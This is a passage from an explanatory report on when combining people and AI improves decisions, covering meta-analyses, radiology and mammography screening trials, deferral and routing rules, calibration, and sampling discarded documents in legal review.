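Both analyses found augmentation on average but no complementarity. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of +0.53 means that the average person with AI outscored about 70% of people without it. The change in the complementarity estimate from −0.23 to −0.35 does not show that collaboration is getting worse, because the confidence intervals overlap widely (−0.39 to −0.07 and −0.52 to −0.18). The newer estimate comes from only 54 experiments because most studies of generative AI never tested the AI alone. Removing eight outlying experiments shrank it to −0.20.

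In 2024, the result depended heavily on which party was better alone. When people were better, the pair beat both (g = +0.46). When the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrated this with a study by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same interface and the same AI accuracy for several tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
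| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying photographs of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. Stubbornness could produce much the same pattern, because people who favour their own first answer lose little if it is usually better than the AI's, and a lot if it is not. Under either explanation, someone who adds a human check to a machine that outperforms its reviewers should expect to lose accuracy unless a test shows otherwise.

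The 2024 findings also varied by type of task. Combining people and machines was associated with performance losses when the task was choosing between fixed options (g = −0.27) and with gains when it was creating content such as text or images (g = +0.19). With only 34 results for creating content, that gain was not clearly different from zero.

In more than 95% of the arrangements in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate subtasks in advance. Their average effect was positive (g = +0.22) but far from conclusive. In the 2026 update, some division of labour was associated with both more augmentation (p = 0.005) and better results relative to the better of the two working alone (p = 0.031). This supports splitting a decision into steps and giving each step to whichever does it best, instead of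 having a person repeat the machine's work.

The support is modest, however. Vaccaro and colleagues called these comparisons exploratory. They tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, so a result with a p-value of 0.031 could well be due to chance. Experiments that divided the labour may also have differed in other ways, such as using easier tasks. The results varied widely. I² estimates how much of the variation between results reflects real differences rather than sampling error, and for the comparison with the better party it was 93.8% in 2026. An average over such different experiments is a poor guide to what will happen in a particular hospital or bank.

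The update itself divided analytical work between people and AI. The researchers set the criteria in advance, then AI agents screened 15,495 records, selected 2,403 for a closer look, kept 420 and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, which they called a sanity check, not a formal test of reliability. A second agent, built on another company's model, agreed with 90% of a sample of screening decisions and 83% of the decisions on full papers. It found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes in the 30 papers whose data it checked. But models from different companies can make the same mistakes, and small samples can miss rare ones. The +0.53 may also be inflated, because smaller experiments reported larger benefits over people alone.

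The experiments may also underestimate what practised users can do. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. Participants typically judged about 30 cases in one session, without practice, and never learned which answers were right. Only ten papers included conditions with such feedback. The average difference between person and AI together and the better of the two alone was +0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, although neither figure was clearly different from zero. When the AI explained its answers, the gap was wider, with averages of +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without.

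None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so something else may explain the difference. Even so, a designer who tests people on their first day with a system won't measure how well they perform after practice. It is better to let them practise with feedback, then score them on new cases.

### Why good predictions did not help radiologists

In a study first released as a working paper in 2023, Agarwal and colleagues examined why experts gain so little from accurate predictions. They asked 227 professional radiologists to estimate the probability of abnormalities on chest X-rays, and randomly varied whether the radiologists also received the patient's clinical history, the predictions of an image-reading program called CheXpert, both or neither. CheXpert used only the image, so radiologists with the history had information that the program lacked. In theory, a human check should be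 most valuable in this situation.

The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case receives a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. CheXpert's AUC was 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical formula that combined its predictions with the radiologists' unaided estimates reached 0.88, so using both could improve accuracy. Seeing clinical histories brought the radiologists' estimates 4% closer to the reference answer. Seeing CheXpert's predictions did not significantly improve their estimates on average, even though it moved them about 18% closer to CheXpert's.

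The average concealed two opposite effects. The predictions helped when CheXpert was confident that an abnormality was absent, and did harm when it was unsure. To explain this, the researchers modelled how radiologists combine evidence:

log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(own odds)

An ideal reasoner would set both weights, b and d, to 1 and count only the new part of the AI's evidence. The radiologists' estimated weights were 0.26 for the AI and 0.88 for their own opinion. Giving the AI too little weight wastes information, but in this model it cannot make a decision worse. The harm came from the radiologists treating the AI's prediction as independent of their own, although both were based on the same X-ray.

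An invented example shows how this can mislead. Suppose 15% of patients have a condition. A radiologist sees a shadow and puts the probability at 60%, and the program then gives 30%. A radiologist who treats the program's estimate as independent evidence will become more confident, because 30% is twice the usual rate. But that estimate is based on the same shadow and would normally be higher if the shadow meant disease, so it is a reason for doubt. The researchers estimated that treating the two as independent would push radiologists in the wrong direction in 22.5% of assessments, and in those assessments seeing the prediction did move them further from the reference answer.

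Agarwal and colleagues concluded that most cases should go either to the radiologist or to the program, and few to a radiologist who sees the program's prediction. About 48% of the radiologists did improve with the program's help. The result may not carry over to other tools. The program, CheXpert, dates from 2019 and gives only a probability, without reasons, and the radiologists saw only 50 examples of its output beforehand. The researchers left open whether the same would hold for generative AI.

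### When combining should help

Two theoretical papers from 2026 explain when to expect a gain. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, split the effect of assistance into two parts:

benefit over the person alone = value of the AI's new information − cost of using it badly

New information can be worth far more than either party's separate score suggests. In one example, a disease affects 0.1% of people, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A flag from one of them means only a 6.5% chance of disease. Flags from both raise it to 83.1% if their errors are independent. If both read the same image and always raised the same false alarms, the chance would still be 6.5%, and a doctor who assumed independence would be badly overconfident.

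Amin and colleagues define overlap as the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. They then work out what happens when a person double-counts this shared evidence:

- With low overlap, even a weak AI helps.
- With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes the person worse, and only a stronger one brings a gain.
- With high overlap, assistance never pays. The best choice switches directly from the person alone to the AI alone as the AI improves.

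In this model, if the AI keeps improving and people never learn to use it better, the AI alone eventually performs best at every level of overlap. More training on the same kind of data makes the AI more accurate but leaves the overlap roughly unchanged. The overlap falls if the AI gains evidence the person lacks, such as readings from a new sensor, or if the person spends less time on evidence the AI already covers.

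The model assumes that people know how reliable the AI is, which is often untrue of a new system. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, asked when someone who doubts the AI's quality can still be certain to gain from it. They compared the pair with the person alone, so what they call complementarity is augmentation in the terms used here. For numerical predictions, their condition is

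γ < δ × (variance of the person's errors ÷ variance of the person's estimates)

Here δ is the weakest link between the AI's predictions and the truth that the person considers plausible, and γ is the strongest plausible link between the person's errors and the AI's (both measured as covariances). If their errors are unrelated or tend to go in opposite directions, γ is zero or negative, and any AI with some minimum link to the truth is certain to help. If their errors tend to go in the same direction, a gain is certain only when the AI is good enough or the person is poor enough. An AI that makes the same mistakes as an expert is therefore unlikely to guarantee a gain when the expert's estimates contain little error.

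Byun and Wilder then compared human forecasts with those of GPT-5 models. The human and model errors had a correlation of 0.96 on forecasting questions about real events and 0.22 on predictions of the results of 43 social science experiments. Telling the model to take a contrarian view lowered the correlation to 0.50 for the real events and −0.34 for the experiments, the only negative correlation that any of their prompts produced. Even in that case, the combined forecast's mean squared error was only about 6% lower than that of the best forecast based on the human predictions alone.

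According to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, however, groups that mixed several people with several AI models diagnosed text-based cases most accurately, because people and models made systematically different errors. These groups pooled their members' diagnoses, whereas the radiologists had to weigh a prediction in their heads.

A designer can use the agreement table to find out which situation applies. In the example, the machine is wrong in 12% of cases and the person in 24%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 29 cases out of 1,000. The actual number is 60, so the machine and the person make many of their mistakes on the same cases. This overlap lowers the best score they could reach together from 97% to 94%.

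## Decide which cases a person should see

The agreement table counts the cases where a person could correct the machine, but a live system has to pick them out before anyone knows the right answer. Deferral means the machine passes a case to a person instead of deciding it. Many systems defer the cases on which the machine is least certain, which makes sense only if people are good at those cases.

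### The routing rule

For each case, let M be the machine's expected loss, P the person's expected loss and c the cost of a review. An expected loss is the chance of each possible error multiplied by what it costs, added together. The organisation can expect to lose M if the machine decides and P + c if a person does. As long as there are enough reviewers, the choice in one case does not affect the others, so the total loss is lowest when every case takes the cheaper route. A case should therefore go to a person when

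M > P + c

The improvement a person brings, M − P, must exceed the cost of the review. The earlier formula for checking a machine's output, p × d × L > c, follows from this rule if reviewers correct a share d of the machine's errors and never change a right answer to a wrong one.

P has to reflect how reviewers will work. If they see the machine's answer first, P is the combined loss of person and machine, which can be higher than the person's alone. In the CheXpert study, radiologists did worse with the program's predictions than without them when the program was unsure, and those are the cases a router tends to send to people.

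Suppose an organisation has 10,000 cases in three groups, and every error is equally serious.

| Group | Cases | Machine's errors | Person's errors | Errors prevented by 100 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8,000 | 40 (0.5%) | 160 (2%) | −1.5 |
| B | 1,500 | 150 (10%) | 60 (4%) | 6 |
| C | 500 | 200 (40%) | 190 (38%) | 2 |
| Total | 10,000 | 390 | 410 | |

The machine alone makes 390 errors and people alone make 410. The staff have time for 500 reviews, and the result depends on which cases they get:

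| Cases sent to people | Errors left |
|---|---|
| None | 390 |
| 500 chosen at random | 391 |
| The 500 least certain (all of C) | 380 |
| 500 from B, where people help most | 360 |

Sending people the least certain cases prevents 10 errors, while sending them cases from B prevents 30 with the same amount of work. The machine is wrong four times as often in C as in B, but people do nearly as badly in C as the machine does. With 2,000 reviews, the staff could review all of B and C, which would leave 290 errors. Any further reviews would have to come from A and would make the results worse.

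Whether a group of cases should go to people can depend on the price of a review. If an error costs $400, a review saves $24 on average in B and $8 in C. At $5 a review, both groups should go to people. At $10, C should stay with the machine, even though the machine gets 40% of those cases wrong. A designer who finds a group like C should also look for a third option, such as another test or a specialist, because neither the machine nor the current reviewers handle it well.

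The error rates come from past cases that both the machine and people have judged. Large differences can be detected with fewer cases than small ones. If the machine and people judge separate samples, about 280 cases each give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 10% and 4% at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a difference between 40% and 38% would take more than 9,000 each. A designer can therefore find groups like B with a modest test, without determining the exact ranking of the others.

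### Chow's rule

The routing rule is simpler if a review always costs the same and the reviewer is equally good at every case, because P + c is then a constant, k. If every error has a loss of 1, the machine's expected loss is one minus its confidence, which is the probability of its most likely answer. The machine should therefore decide only when its confidence is at least 1 − k. This is Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, who analysed the trade-off between errors and rejected cases in a 1970 paper on pattern recognition.

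For a yes-or-no question, where p is the probability of yes, the rule creates three zones:

- If p is above 1 − k, the machine answers yes.
- If p is below k, the machine answers no.
- If p is in between, a person decides.

With k = 0.2, the machine answers yes above 80% and no below 20%. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that this rule doesn't require an exact probability. The decision is the same at 88% as at 96%, so the software only has to put each case on the right side of each threshold.

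The zones become lopsided when one error is worse than the other. Suppose a bank loses $5,000 when it misses a launderer and $100 when it freezes an innocent account, and pays $10 for a review that is always correct. It should clear an account automatically only if the probability of laundering is below 10 ÷ 5,000, or 0.2%, and freeze one automatically only if the probability is above 1 − 10 ÷ 100, or 90%. It should send every account in between to an analyst.

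In the example with 10,000 cases, Chow's rule sends group C to people first. People's error rates differ between groups, and the rule can't account for this. Its choice would be right if the rates were the same.

### Learning to defer

In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) dropped the assumption that the reviewer's expected loss is the same for every example. They called the result learning to defer and proved that the older approach is the special case in which the assumption holds. They imagined a program that detects melanoma but is poor at recognising the kind without pigment. An ordinary rejection rule would pass those patients to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising that kind, the program should decide even though its confidence is low. It should defer on an illness that the doctor knows well, even when it is fairly confident.

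The same reasoning applies to fairness. If a judge or doctor is biased against a group, a less biased program should defer to them less often in cases involving that group. Madras and colleagues tested this with three simulated decision-makers, one accurate, one highly biased and one inconsistent. In each simulation, a program that accounted for the person's weaknesses could make the whole system more accurate or fairer.

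Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed how to train the program and the router together. They treat "ask the expert" as one more possible answer. For each training example, they need the correct answer and the expert's answer. The program spreads a total score of 1 over all its options, and training minimises

−log(score of the correct answer) − e × log(score of "ask the expert")

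where e is 1 if the expert was right and 0 if not. If the program could learn this perfectly, the scores for any case would be

- score of an answer = probability that it is correct ÷ (1 + probability that the expert is right)
- score of "ask the expert" = probability that the expert is right ÷ (1 + probability that the expert is right)

Both scores have the same denominator, so the program or the expert scores higher depending on which is more likely to be right. In group B, the program scores 0.90 ÷ 1.96, or 0.46, and the expert scores 0.96 ÷ 1.96, or 0.49, so the program defers to the expert. In group A, the program scores 0.503 and the expert 0.495, so the program decides. Mozannar and Sontag note that a designer can also add a penalty for asking the expert.

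Training the program and the router together matters most when the program is too simple to be good at everything. Mozannar and Sontag describe a population in which the expert judges the larger group perfectly. A simple program trained on its own has to fit both groups and may fit neither. If it is trained with the router, it can specialize in the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert. But such a program may be bad at the cases it normally passes on, so it makes a poor substitute when the expert is away.

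These methods have had little testing with working professionals. The expert decisions in Mozannar and Sontag's chest X-ray experiment were synthetic, and Madras and colleagues used partly synthetic data because real decisions were hard to obtain. An organisation may also have dozens of reviewers and only a few known answers from each. Madras and colleagues suggest pooling many people's decisions, which works if their mistakes follow common patterns. Reviewers' error rates may also change once the router sends them a different mix of cases than they saw when producing the training data. A simple table of error rates by type of case, like the one above, applies much of the same idea and is easier to check and update.

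### Calibration and scarce staff

All of these rules rely on the machine's estimate of its own accuracy. The estimate is calibrated if it matches actual accuracy, so that 80% of answers given at 80% confidence are right. If the threshold is 90% and a program reports 95% confidence on cases where it is right 85% of the time, it will keep cases that a person should have seen. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class.

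Isotonic regression is a common way to correct a program's stated confidence. The designer takes cases with known answers that the program did not train on, sorts them by stated confidence, and fits a curve of actual accuracy that may rise or stay level but never fall. The system then replaces each stated confidence with the corresponding accuracy on the curve.

Routing requires confidence that is well calibrated and also tends to be higher when the program is right than when it is wrong. A program that is right 69% of the time and reports 69% confidence on every case is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help a router choose between cases. AUC can also measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, with right and wrong answers in place of positive and negative cases. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

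When reviewers are scarce, a case can pass the test M > P + c and still have to wait, because reviewing another case would prevent more loss in the same time. The designer should rank cases by the loss prevented per minute of review, (M − P) ÷ minutes, and work down the list until the time runs out. This order can differ from a ranking by gain per case. If a case from B takes ten minutes and one from C takes three, 100 minutes of review prevent 0.60 errors in B and 0.67 in C, so C should go first even though reviewing a single case prevents more errors in B.

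Another approach fixes the share of cases that people will see. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes a method by Pietraszek that minimises the cost of errors while keeping the share of cases left to people below a set limit. A fixed share makes the reviewers' workload predictable, but some difficult cases will go unseen on days when there are many. With a fixed threshold, every case is held to the same standard, but the workload varies. Either way, the benefit of the last case reviewed shows what extra staff would be worth. In the example, with errors at $400, the next 100 reviews from B would save $2,400.

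### One reader or two

The best evidence on routing cases in practice comes from breast screening. In much of Europe, two radiologists read every mammogram, although fewer than 1% of the women have cancer. The Swedish MASAI trial used AI to decide which mammograms a second radiologist should read.

In the study that Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists saw the score. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious areas, which the radiologists looked at after a first reading without the marks. They were instructed to recall women in the top 1% of risk scores for further tests unless the alarm was obviously false. In the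 comparison group, two radiologists read every image without AI. Before each session, the radiologist rolled a die to decide which group to read.

In the first 80,000 women, the score separated the cases very well:

| Risk score | Radiologists | Women | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

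The second radiologist saw only 7% of the women, but 85% of the detected cancers were among them. The table leaves out cancers that the program and the radiologist both missed. Interval cancers are those that screening does not find and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last one. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies of the same software in which only 45% of interval cancers had a score of 10, so more than half would have had a single reader under the MASAI rule.

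The full trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to an AI group or a comparison group. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that radiologists made 61,248 readings in the AI group and 109,692 in the comparison group, or 44% fewer with AI. They found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it. The false positive rate was practically the same in both groups. Recalls were 8% higher with AI, which could be chance.

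Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported the main outcome, the number of interval cancers, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (*The Lancet*, January 2026).

| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

This was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than an agreed margin. The researchers would accept up to 20% more interval cancers in return for less work. The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is just below 1.20, so the method passed. The interval also includes 1, so the trial did not prove that AI reduced the rate. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening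 results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) nevertheless presents the difference, 82 cancers against 93, as a 12% reduction due to AI.

The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant (p = 0.031), but it needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity is the share of all cancers, those found at screening plus interval cancers, that screening found: 338 of 420 with AI and 262 of 355 without it. Because women were assigned at random, the two groups should have started with about the same number of cancers. Screening with AI found 76 more, yet only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years, so most of the extra cancers would probably have come to light later, or never. Finding a cancer early can save a life, but finding one that would never have caused harm leads to needless treatment. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, notes that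 none of the three MASAI analyses had overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer as an endpoint.

The trial also tested routing and detection support together. Sending fewer images to a second radiologist reduced the radiologists' workload. The detection of extra cancers may be due more to the marks and risk scores, which the radiologists in the comparison group did not have. To separate the two effects, a trial would need a third group in which two radiologists read every image with the program's help.

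### Leaving images unread

In MASAI, a radiologist still looked at every image. Under the routing rule, that may not be worthwhile for the lowest scores. Radiologists would need to read 5,000 examinations with scores of 1 to 7 to find one cancer, which would take 100 hours at the 50 examinations an hour that Lång and colleagues assume. They might find more cancers by spending those hours elsewhere.

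*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), published in *Nature Medicine*, reports a trial in Córdoba, Spain, that compared two strategies for reading images from the same 31,301 women, who had routine screening between March 2022 and January 2024. In one, two radiologists read every image independently. In the other, an AI program classified low-risk images as normal without any human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support.

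| | Change with AI | 95% confidence interval | Non-inferior? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | +15.2% (from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women) | +6.6% to +24.4% | Yes, and significantly higher |
| Women recalled | +14.8% | +9.0% to +20.6% | No |

The radiologists' workload, the third main outcome, fell by 63.6%. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports recall rates of 5.5% with the AI strategy and 4.8% without it, and writes that recall met the non-inferiority test. According to the trial's abstract, it did not. For every 1,000 women screened, the AI strategy found about one more cancer and recalled seven more women, so the share of recalled women who had cancer stayed at about 13%. Whether the extra cancers found justify the extra recalls is a value judgement, and the saving in radiologists' time does not settle it.

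The results also differed by type of image. With ordinary digital mammograms, the AI strategy found 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women and raised the recall rate by 1.3 percentage points. With tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional picture of the breast, the detection and recall rates stayed about the same and the workload fell by 65.5%. Because two radiologists also read every image in the standard strategy, the trial could detect cancers that only the AI strategy missed. Detecting cancers that both strategies missed would require following the women for longer, and interval cancers were not among the trial's main outcomes.

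The German PRAIM study is much larger but has a weaker design. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 461,818 women at 12 sites. Vara's software sorted cases much as Chow's rule does. It labelled 57% of the examinations "normal" and 1.5% highly suspicious, and left the rest unlabelled. If a radiologist judged a highly suspicious examination to be clear, the software showed an alert prompting a second look. The radiologist could accept or reject the alert.

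After statistical adjustment, radiologists using AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women and those without it found 5.7, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was 2.5% lower with AI, which met the study's non-inferiority margin of 10%. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, so 38% of the women recalled after an alert had cancer.

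The adjustment matters because PRAIM did not assign women at random. The radiologists chose when to use the AI viewer, and some opened it for the images labelled "normal" and switched to their usual software for the others. The images read without AI therefore contained more cancer than they would have under random assignment. The researchers had to change their analysis plan and reweight the cases by the software's label and the radiologists involved. Before adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000. The researchers checked the method with simulations and several alternative analyses, but a randomised trial would not have needed this adjustment. Vara employees were among the paper's authors.

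Eisemann and colleagues then calculated that if nobody had read the images labelled "normal", readings would have fallen by 57% and recalls by 15%, while the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI. In the AI group, radiologists recalled 1,905 women whose images had the "normal" label and found 20 cancers among them, or one for every 95 recalls. Without those readings, the 20 cancers would have been missed and nearly 1,900 women would have been spared a false alarm.

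The calculation predicts fewer recalls, but recalls rose in Córdoba, where radiologists did leave images unread. One possible reason is the timing of the advice. In PRAIM, the alert appeared only after a radiologist had judged the image clear, and Eisemann and colleagues argue that this limits false alarms. But the programs, countries and recall rates also differed, so the comparison cannot establish the reason. PRAIM also had no data on interval cancers, so a cancer that both the software and the radiologists missed would count as a correct "normal" label. A programme that leaves images unread needs a way to check a sample of them.

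### What the savings are worth, and where to set the threshold

A large cut in readings can free little time. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* found that Norwegian breast radiologists spent about 9% of their working days in 2024 reading screening images, so a 44% cut in reading would free about 4% of their time. Routing can also create work elsewhere. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, replacing the second human reader with AI reduced readings by 46%. But the AI and the remaining reader disagreed more often than two people had, and cases needing arbitration rose by 142% at one centre and 22% at the other. The term c in the routing rule should include this follow-up work.

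The threshold determines how much risk an organisation takes for each hour it saves. *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening*, an early study from 2019, tested several thresholds on 2,652 past examinations. Leaving examinations with scores of 1 and 2 unread cut the work by 17% and missed 1% of the cancers. Extending this to scores of 5 and below cut the work by 47% but missed 7% of the cancers. The extra examinations left unread at the higher threshold therefore contained many more cancers per examination than those with scores of 1 and 2.

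A threshold that works for one version of a program or in one clinic may not work for another. MASAI's software was supposed to give about a tenth of women a score of 10, but gave it to only 7%. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that British researchers had to reset the threshold when they ran Google's mammography program at 12 NHS sites, because the new images differed too much from the earlier ones. The program did not influence patients' care during this test, so the researchers found the problem before it could do harm.

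Updates can have uneven effects too. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of Transpara on the same kind of task. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the share hardly changed (44.5% and 45.0%). The update helped the program recognise cancers that radiologists already find, but not the ones they miss, where a second look could help most.

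### When confidence is a poor guide

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested routing on a much more varied set of 1,886 questions from nine sources. Some tested expert science or logic, some required looking up facts or reading long texts, and others asked whether somebody in a conversation was being deceptive. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, answered each question 20 times and stated its confidence each time. The researchers took the most common answer and the average confidence stated for it. Three to five members of the public also answered each question, and the researchers used their majority answer.

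The researchers excluded 300 questions that were too easy for the model. They used 40% of the remainder to calibrate the model's and people's confidence and to choose thresholds, then tested the resulting routing rules on the other 952 questions. The model was right on 68.9% of these and people on 49.9%. The best routing rule reached 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 percentage points over the model alone, or about four questions. The study was far too small to distinguish such a gain from chance, as the researchers estimated that it had a 5.4% probability of detecting one.

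Part of the reason is that people could have corrected the model on only 8.9% of the questions, where they were right and it was wrong. The router also missed most of those questions, because the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. On the questions about deception, the model's confidence had an AUC of about 0.5, which is no better than chance. The thresholds that worked best in calibration left 93% to 99% of the questions to the model.

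As in group C, the least confident cases were a bad choice for human review. On 122 test questions where the model was especially unsure, it was right 37.7% of the time and people working without help were right 28.4% of the time, so sending them all to people would have made the results worse. When people saw the model's two most likely answers with short explanations, they were right 38.3% of the time, mainly because they accepted correct suggestions.

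Xu and colleagues also tried splitting each question into parts and sending people only the parts on which the model had low confidence. This helped with some questions that divided naturally, but not with deception. In one kind of case, the model broke a conversation about gardening into questions about gardening and included none about whether the speaker was behaving suspiciously, so the router could not send that question to a person.

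The volunteers were not specialists, and experts might have answered many more of the science questions correctly. A different model might also estimate its own reliability better. Still, the result shows that a method can work well in breast screening and fail elsewhere. Software that reads mammograms answers the same question every time and is trained on large numbers of images with confirmed diagnoses. In MASAI, detected cancers were over 350 times as common among women with a score of 10 as among those with scores of 1 to 7. GPT-5-mini, by contrast, had to estimate its own reliability on nine kinds of question.

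The type of case may then be a better basis for routing than confidence. In Xu and colleagues' study, people were better than the model at noticing attempts at social manipulation but worse at spotting technical threats. Before building a router, a designer can test whether confidence is a useful signal by sorting past cases into bands of machine confidence and comparing machine and reviewer error rates in each band. If the gap between the two error rates is about the same in every band, the designer cannot use confidence to tell where a person would help, and should repeat the comparison by type of case, source of data or how much information is missing from the file.

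## Check the data that no person looks at

In the Córdoba trial's AI strategy, no radiologist read the mammograms that the software classified as normal. Most large filtering systems work this way. Reviewers see only what the machine keeps, so an organisation can run such a system for years without learning how much important material it discards.

*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that checking the kept items more carefully cannot show whether relevant items were discarded. Two collections could have identical kept items, while every discarded item is irrelevant in one and relevant in the other. Someone who reads only the kept items gets the same answers for both, and no calculation based on those answers can tell the collections apart, so somebody also has to look at the discarded items.

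Reviewers' impressions are a poor substitute for checking the unread data. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, recounts a 1985 study by Blair and Maron in which experienced lawyers searched a large set of documents by keyword. The lawyers believed they were finding at least 75% of the relevant documents but found about 20%.

### How lawyers search a million documents

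In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, and a large company may have to search millions of them. The opponent has a strong incentive to dispute the search, so lawyers have argued about hidden misses more than most professions have. They call sensitivity "recall".

In technology-assisted review, people label some documents as relevant or not, and software uses these labels to rank or classify the rest. Early systems learned from a fixed set of labels. Continuous active learning, now probably the most common method, repeats a cycle:

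1. The software scores every unread document.
2. Reviewers read and label the documents with the highest scores.
3. The software learns from the new labels and scores the rest again.
4. The team stops when new batches contain few relevant documents.

People therefore read nearly everything the company hands over, and nobody reads the low-scoring remainder.

Early evidence for such methods came from a 2009 competition run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Grossman and Cormack (2011), in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, compared two teams that used software against law students and professional reviewers who labelled samples by hand. Across five topics, the teams averaged 77% recall and 85% precision, while the manual reviewers averaged 59% and 32%. The difference in precision was far too large to be due to chance,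 but the difference in recall was not statistically significant. One of the two teams, from the University of Waterloo, read about 14,400 documents per topic out of 836,165.

The comparison somewhat favoured the teams, because the reference answers began as the manual reviewers' labels and changed only when a team appealed and a senior lawyer agreed. Cormack had also worked on the Waterloo entry. Still, the study undermined the assumption that it is safest to have people read everything.

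### Sampling the discards

The usual check is the elusion test. Someone reads a random sample of the discarded documents and counts the relevant ones to estimate elusion, the share of all discarded documents that are relevant.

Suppose a filter keeps 100,000 of a million documents, and 9,000 of those it keeps are relevant. A random sample of 3,000 from the 900,000 discards contains three relevant documents, so elusion is 0.1%. The estimated number of misses is 0.001 × 900,000, or 900, and

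recall = 9,000 ÷ (9,000 + 900) = 91%

Three documents are very few to base this estimate on. The exact 95% interval for the number of misses runs from about 190 to 2,630. If there were about 2,630 misses, a sample would contain three or fewer relevant documents only 2.5% of the time, and if there were about 190, it would contain three or more only 2.5% of the time. Recall could therefore be anywhere between 77% and 98%.

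A sample of 3,000 sounds large, but the accuracy of the estimate depends mainly on how many misses the sample contains. The relative error is roughly 1 ÷ √(number found), or 58% for three. If elusion stays at 0.1%, the sample has to grow a great deal to narrow the range:

| Discards read | Relevant ones found | Likely number missed | Recall | Hours at one minute each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 3 | 190 to 2,630 | 77% to 98% | 50 |
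| 10,000 | 10 | 430 to 1,650 | 84% to 95% | 167 |
| 30,000 | 30 | 610 to 1,280 | 88% to 94% | 500 |

If the sample contains no relevant documents, the rule of three gives an upper limit on elusion. The chance of finding none in n documents is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the true elusion. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n, so the tester can be 95% confident that elusion is below that. With a sample of 3,000 documents, that still allows up to 900 misses. To rule out more than 100 misses, the tester would have to read about 27,000 discards and find nothing. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari proved that no other way of choosing documents can do fundamentally better. The number a tester must read always grows in proportion to the size of the discard pile divided by the number of misses to rule out.

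Recall can also be poor when the elusion rate is low. Ahmadia and colleagues, three of whom work for the software company Relativity, describe a collection of 500,000 documents with 10,000 relevant ones. Elusion is only 0.67%, but the discard pile is so large that recall is 67%. Anyone who reports elusion should therefore report recall and its interval too.

The sample is valid only if the team stops changing the filter before anyone reads the sampled documents. If the team uses the misses it finds to improve the filter, it needs a fresh sample to test the new version. Readers who know that the documents come from the discard pile will expect to find nothing, so the team should mix in some documents that the filter kept and not tell readers which are which.

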